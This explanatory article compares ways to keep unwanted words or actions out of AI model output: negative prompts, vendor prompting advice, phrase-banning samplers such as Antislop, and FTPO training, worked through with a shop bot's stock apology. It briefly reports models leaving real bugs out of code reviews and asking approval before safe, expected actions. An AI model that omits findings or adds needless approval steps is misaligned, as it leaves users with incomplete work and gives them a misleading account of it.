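Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, found that a negative prompt can take effect too late to remove an object. They generated images in 30 steps and tracked which part of the picture the model associated with each word. In one example, the model associated "glasses" with a woman's face within the first four steps when the word was in the positive prompt, but not until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt. The two prompts interact only through the unfinished picture, so the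 negative prompt can't act on the glasses until a face has appeared. By then the object may be nearly complete, in which case it stays in the picture.

Applying the negative prompt too early can add the object it was meant to remove. When Ban and colleagues used "glasses" as a negative prompt in only the first three steps, the finished picture contained glasses, but without a negative prompt it had none. Their explanation is that there is nothing to remove at that stage, so subtracting the object's pattern from a plain background leaves a visible outline, just as adding it would. The model then tends to turn the outline into a proper object, which later steps continue to develop.

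This fits the definition of ironic rebound more closely than most results for text, because the comparison is with a picture generated without any mention of glasses. But Ban and colleagues demonstrate it with selected examples and don't report how often it happens. They recommend applying negative prompts in the middle steps, which removed objects with less damage to the rest of the picture.

The same mechanism can't occur within a single token choice in text, because the software subtracts from a finished list of probabilities and there is no half-formed word for the model to complete. A word that the bad prompt makes more likely than its alternatives always becomes less likely relative to them at that step. A word can still become more likely if the bad prompt gives it a lower probability than the good prompt does, as with the refusals of a safety-trained model.

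## Ways to write a prohibition, compared

Most people who write prompts can't change how the software picks tokens, so they can only choose their words. Model developers publish advice on wording, but their advice differs, and Anthropic doesn't always follow its own.

### What developers advise

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to the current Claude models, recommends telling the model what to do instead of what not to do. For example, it replaces "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for flowing prose paragraphs. (Markdown uses symbols to produce headings, lists and bold text.) It also says that the formatting of a prompt may influence the formatting of the reply, so removing markdown from the prompt can reduce it in the output. A bulleted list of rules against bullet points could therefore encourage the model to use them.

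Yet Anthropic's sample prompts often contain prohibitions. One prompt in the same guide calls for prose and then adds "DO NOT use ordered lists" and "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points". To stop Claude from introducing its answers, Anthropic suggests an instruction that quotes the unwanted openings, such as "Here is..." and "Based on...". In another example, Anthropic improves the instruction "NEVER use ellipses" by explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and won't be able to pronounce them. The new version still prohibits ellipses, but Claude can generalise from the explanation.

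Anthropic's guides to individual models compare the options more directly. *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* advises that positive examples of concise replies tend to work better than negative examples or prohibitions. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* also recommends positive examples over prohibitions for the style of progress updates. According to *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, one short instruction to be brief works as well as a list of every unwanted habit.

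Anthropic gives no figures for these claims. Positive examples also differ from prohibitions in two ways, because they show a style instead of describing it, and that style is the wanted one. Even if the examples work better, rewording a "don't" as a "do" may not help. Anthropic hasn't always steered users away from negative examples either, since a Claude system prompt quoted by the blogger Willison includes "using positive and negative examples" among its tips for users.

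OpenAI recommends naming stock phrases to avoid. The sample prompt in *Using GPT-6* lists several, including "delve", "it's worth noting" and "This isn't about X. It's about Y." The prompt also describes types of unwanted wording, such as canned transitions, and asks for plain verbs instead. OpenAI gives no test results for this prompt and advises developers to evaluate it on their own model and tasks.

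OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% in a sample of internal coding tests. But its advice on leaner prompts covers repeated instructions and examples of every kind, so the gain isn't evidence about prohibitions in particular. OpenAI separately warns that repeating rules such as "do not mutate" can make the model ask for approval before safe, expected actions.

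Google Cloud offers a prompt template with a section for "Dos and don'ts". Its sample constraint for a maths tutor combines the two, telling the tutor not to give the answer directly but to give hints instead. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* recommends showing the model what a good response looks like and doesn't discuss bad ones.

darioairoldi's summary of Google's Gemini guide, in *Appendix 03*, recommends positive patterns over "anti-patterns". It contrasts two haiku prompts. One forbids ending with a question and shows a poem that ends with one, while the other asks for an assertion at the end and shows a poem that has one. Because both the instruction and the poem differ, a test of these prompts couldn't separate the effect of the wording from that of the example.

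### One ban in five versions

The shop could try to keep "We apologise for any inconvenience" out of its bot's replies in any of these ways:

| Method | What the shop writes or does |
|---|---|
| Name the phrase | Do not write "We apologise for any inconvenience". |
| Describe its type | Do not use apologies that would fit any complaint. |
| State the alternative | Start with what went wrong for this customer, then say what we will do about it. |
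| Give a wrong and right pair | Wrong: "We apologise for any inconvenience." Right: "I'm sorry your mug arrived broken." |
| Block the string | Leave the phrase out of the prompt and have the software prevent it. |

### Naming or describing the phrase

Naming the phrase makes clear what the shop has forbidden, and a model that reasons first can check its draft for those words. Prohibitions of this kind removed most uses of the forbidden words in the Taboo experiments. But the ban covers only the named phrase, so a bot can obey it and still give the customer a stock apology such as "Sorry for any inconvenience caused".

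A description covers such variants and keeps the exact phrase out of the context, so the bot can't copy it from there. When developers turn off reasoning in Claude Opus 5, the model sometimes prints internal tags, the labels that separate its reasoning from its reply. Anthropic found that a general rule against internal or system tags was more effective than instructions naming the thinking tags. This one case supports describing the unwanted output over naming it, but it doesn't support positive over negative wording, because the general rule is still a prohibition.

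Anthropic also warns that telling Opus 5 not to think makes these tags leak more often. This is the closest any of these guides comes to reporting ironic rebound. However, "do not think" forbids a process and doesn't mention the tags, so the leak may have little to do with priming by a word.

Describing something without naming it can still activate the concept in the model, as Ramnauth and Scassellati found with a description of a polar bear. This matters less for the shop than it would for a secret or a dangerous topic, because the bot is allowed to apologise as long as it avoids the stock wording. Gumaan's results with failed tool calls suggest that replacing exact wording with a description can reduce copying, though those descriptions recorded a failure and didn't forbid anything.

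A vague description can suppress too much. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.8 may follow "don't nitpick" in a code review more faithfully than earlier models did. The model may investigate the code just as thoroughly but leave out real bugs it considers minor. Anthropic recommends a concrete threshold instead, such as reporting any bug that could cause a test failure. Similarly, a bot told to avoid "generic" language might drop a useful sentence about the returns policy because it appears in many replies.

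### Stating the alternative

A prohibition leaves the model to choose a replacement, which may be just as repetitive. Opus 4.8 habitually designs web pages with cream backgrounds and serif headings. According to Anthropic, instructions such as "don't use cream" tend to make it switch to another fixed set of colours rather than vary its designs.

Two other methods worked reliably, although Anthropic again gives no numbers. One was to specify the wanted design in detail. The other was to have the model propose four different designs and ask the user to choose one before building it.

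Anthropic describes a similar problem with fonts in its general guide. In a sample prompt, it tells Claude to avoid overused fonts such as Inter and Arial, then warns that Claude still tends to settle on other common choices, such as Space Grotesk. A bot told not to write "We apologise for any inconvenience" might start every reply with "We're sorry for the trouble". Telling it to name the customer's problem makes this less likely, because the opening has to change with the complaint.

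A wrong and right pair also gives the model an alternative. The pairs that Gao and Das tested worked better than two good examples, while Anthropic prefers positive examples for Opus 4.8. The two don't necessarily conflict, since Anthropic doesn't mention pairs of answers to the same question. For the shop, the drawback of a pair is that it puts the stock apology in the context. A single right answer might encourage the bot to reuse "I'm sorry your mug arrived broken" as a new stock phrase. Google Cloud warns that too many examples can make a model follow them too closely, and recommends varied ones.

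### Blocking the string

Software can enforce a ban on specific words or phrases without the prompt mentioning them. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this for phrases that models overuse. They compared 2,000 pieces of creative writing by Gemma-3-12B with human text. The name "Elara" was about 85,500 times as common in the model's writing, and the words "heart", "hammered" and "ribs" appeared together about 1,200 times as often.

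The simplest way to block such a phrase is to ban its first token, but this blocks harmless text too, as token bans did in the Taboo study. The Antislop sampler avoids this by waiting for the whole phrase:

1. The model writes normally while the software checks for banned phrases.
2. When one appears, the software returns to the phrase's first token.
3. It multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1.
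4. It discards tokens that are now much less likely than the top choice, and draws again from the rest.
5. If it draws the same token again, it allows the phrase at that point, which prevents an endless loop.

If the shop bans "We apologise for any inconvenience", the software goes back to "We", so the reply may begin differently. If the shop bans only "for any inconvenience", the software goes back to "for", and the bot could continue "We apologise" with "that your mug arrived broken".

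When s is below 1, the model can still write a banned word if there is no good alternative. In an example from Paech and colleagues, "tapestry" is on the ban list, but a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The word has a probability of 0.99, and the next option, "mural", has 0.0005. With s = 0.2, the probability of "tapestry" falls to 0.99 × 10⁻² = 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely, below the cut-off of a tenth, so the model writes "tapestry".

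At s = 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of banned phrases from ordinary writing but fully allowed them when a prompt asked for them. The shop would need this flexibility if a customer asked the bot to explain a sentence from an earlier email.

In tests by Paech and colleagues, the sampler's full-strength ban removed every listed phrase from Gemma's writing, even with 8,000 patterns on the list, and the writing scored slightly higher for quality than it did without the ban. Banning the first token of each pattern on the same list cut the score from 67.8 to 28 out of 100. GPT-5 gave these scores, and the researchers call for human raters to repeat the test.

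The sampler can also block sentence patterns, such as "It's not X, it's Y", which it removed completely from a small Qwen model's output. But a blocked model may produce other clichés instead. The software that builds the ban lists can run extra rounds to catch overused phrases that appear after the first ban. Paech and colleagues cite earlier work on translation in which models replaced banned words with slightly different spellings or related word forms.

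Going back and rewriting slows the sampler, which produced 69% less text per second with 1,000 banned patterns and 96% less with 8,000. A shop with five banned phrases would probably lose far less speed. The version for hosted models also needs the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which OpenAI doesn't provide when a GPT-6 model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra always reasons first, so the shop couldn't use this sampler with it. It could instead check each finished reply and remove the phrase or request a new reply. Anthropic suggests removing leftover introductions from Claude's answers this way.

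### Training the ban into the model

To avoid the loss of speed, Paech and colleagues trained models not to use the phrases. Each time the sampler went back, they recorded the rejected token and several suitable alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Nadia" and "Freya".

Their training method, FTPO, raises the logits of the alternatives relative to the rejected token. It stops pushing an alternative once that token leads by a set margin, and it penalises changes to the rest of the vocabulary. They compared it with ordinary preference training (DPO) on the same data for Gemma-3-12B:

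| Training | Uses removed, 2,000 banned patterns | Writing quality | Uses removed, 8,000 banned patterns | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 0% | 67.8 |
| DPO | 82.0% | 63.0 | 81.4% | 54.6 |
| FTPO | 92.4% | 68.9 | 83.4% | 67.5 |

With the longest list, DPO also reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by 26%, compared with 5% for FTPO. FTPO was less effective on Llama-3.3-70B, where it removed only 66% of uses. That model tended to repeat itself after training, so the researchers had to train only its last component.

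Paech and colleagues didn't test a ban list in the prompt. They write that such lists have limited effect and may backfire, but the study they cite, Castricato and colleagues' work on pink elephants, found only a slight backfire in one model. *Antislop* therefore shows that blocking and training can work well, but not that they work better than a prohibition in the prompt. The Taboo study compared a prohibition with blocking, and in Gemma-3-4B the prohibition worked almost as well. The shop may therefore not need a decoder-level ban if it can accept an occasional failure.

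### When a positive restatement isn't enough

A positive instruction often means something different from the prohibition it replaces. For example, "write in flowing prose" rules out a string of fragments, which "don't use markdown" allows, but it still permits bold words, which are markdown. If the shop's website can't display markdown, its prompt has to rule out markdown, whatever other instructions it includes.

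The shop's alternative wording has the same gap. A bot can follow it exactly, starting with the broken mug and promising a new one, and still add "We apologise for any inconvenience" at the end. A short ban on the phrase closes this gap, while the positive instruction gives the bot something better to write.

Precision matters more when a prohibition covers actions. For agents that handle money, Anthropic recommends a prompt that tells Claude never to send a payment itself, even when a person says they have approved it. The prompt then tells Claude to prepare the payment request and let a person release the payment. Alone, this second instruction would leave some doubt about whether Claude could send an approved payment.

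Anthropic notes that the prompt guides Claude but doesn't enforce anything, so it advises developers whose agents must never make payments to leave out any tool that can move money. Like blocking a string outside the prompt, omitting the tool works however the model interprets the prohibition.

### Comparing the versions

The shop can test the five versions on the same set of customer messages, along with a prompt that doesn't mention apologies. If one version left the phrase in 6% of replies and another in 3%, the shop would need about 750 replies per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

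A comparison isolates the effect of negative wording only if both instructions require the same behaviour. "Start with the customer's specific problem" and "Do not start with anything except the customer's specific problem" are equivalent in this way. "Do not use stock apologies" is not equivalent to the first instruction, because it doesn't specify what the bot should write instead.

The shop should count close variants as well as the banned phrase itself. Otherwise, a ban on the exact phrase would get a perfect score even if every customer received "Sorry for any inconvenience caused".
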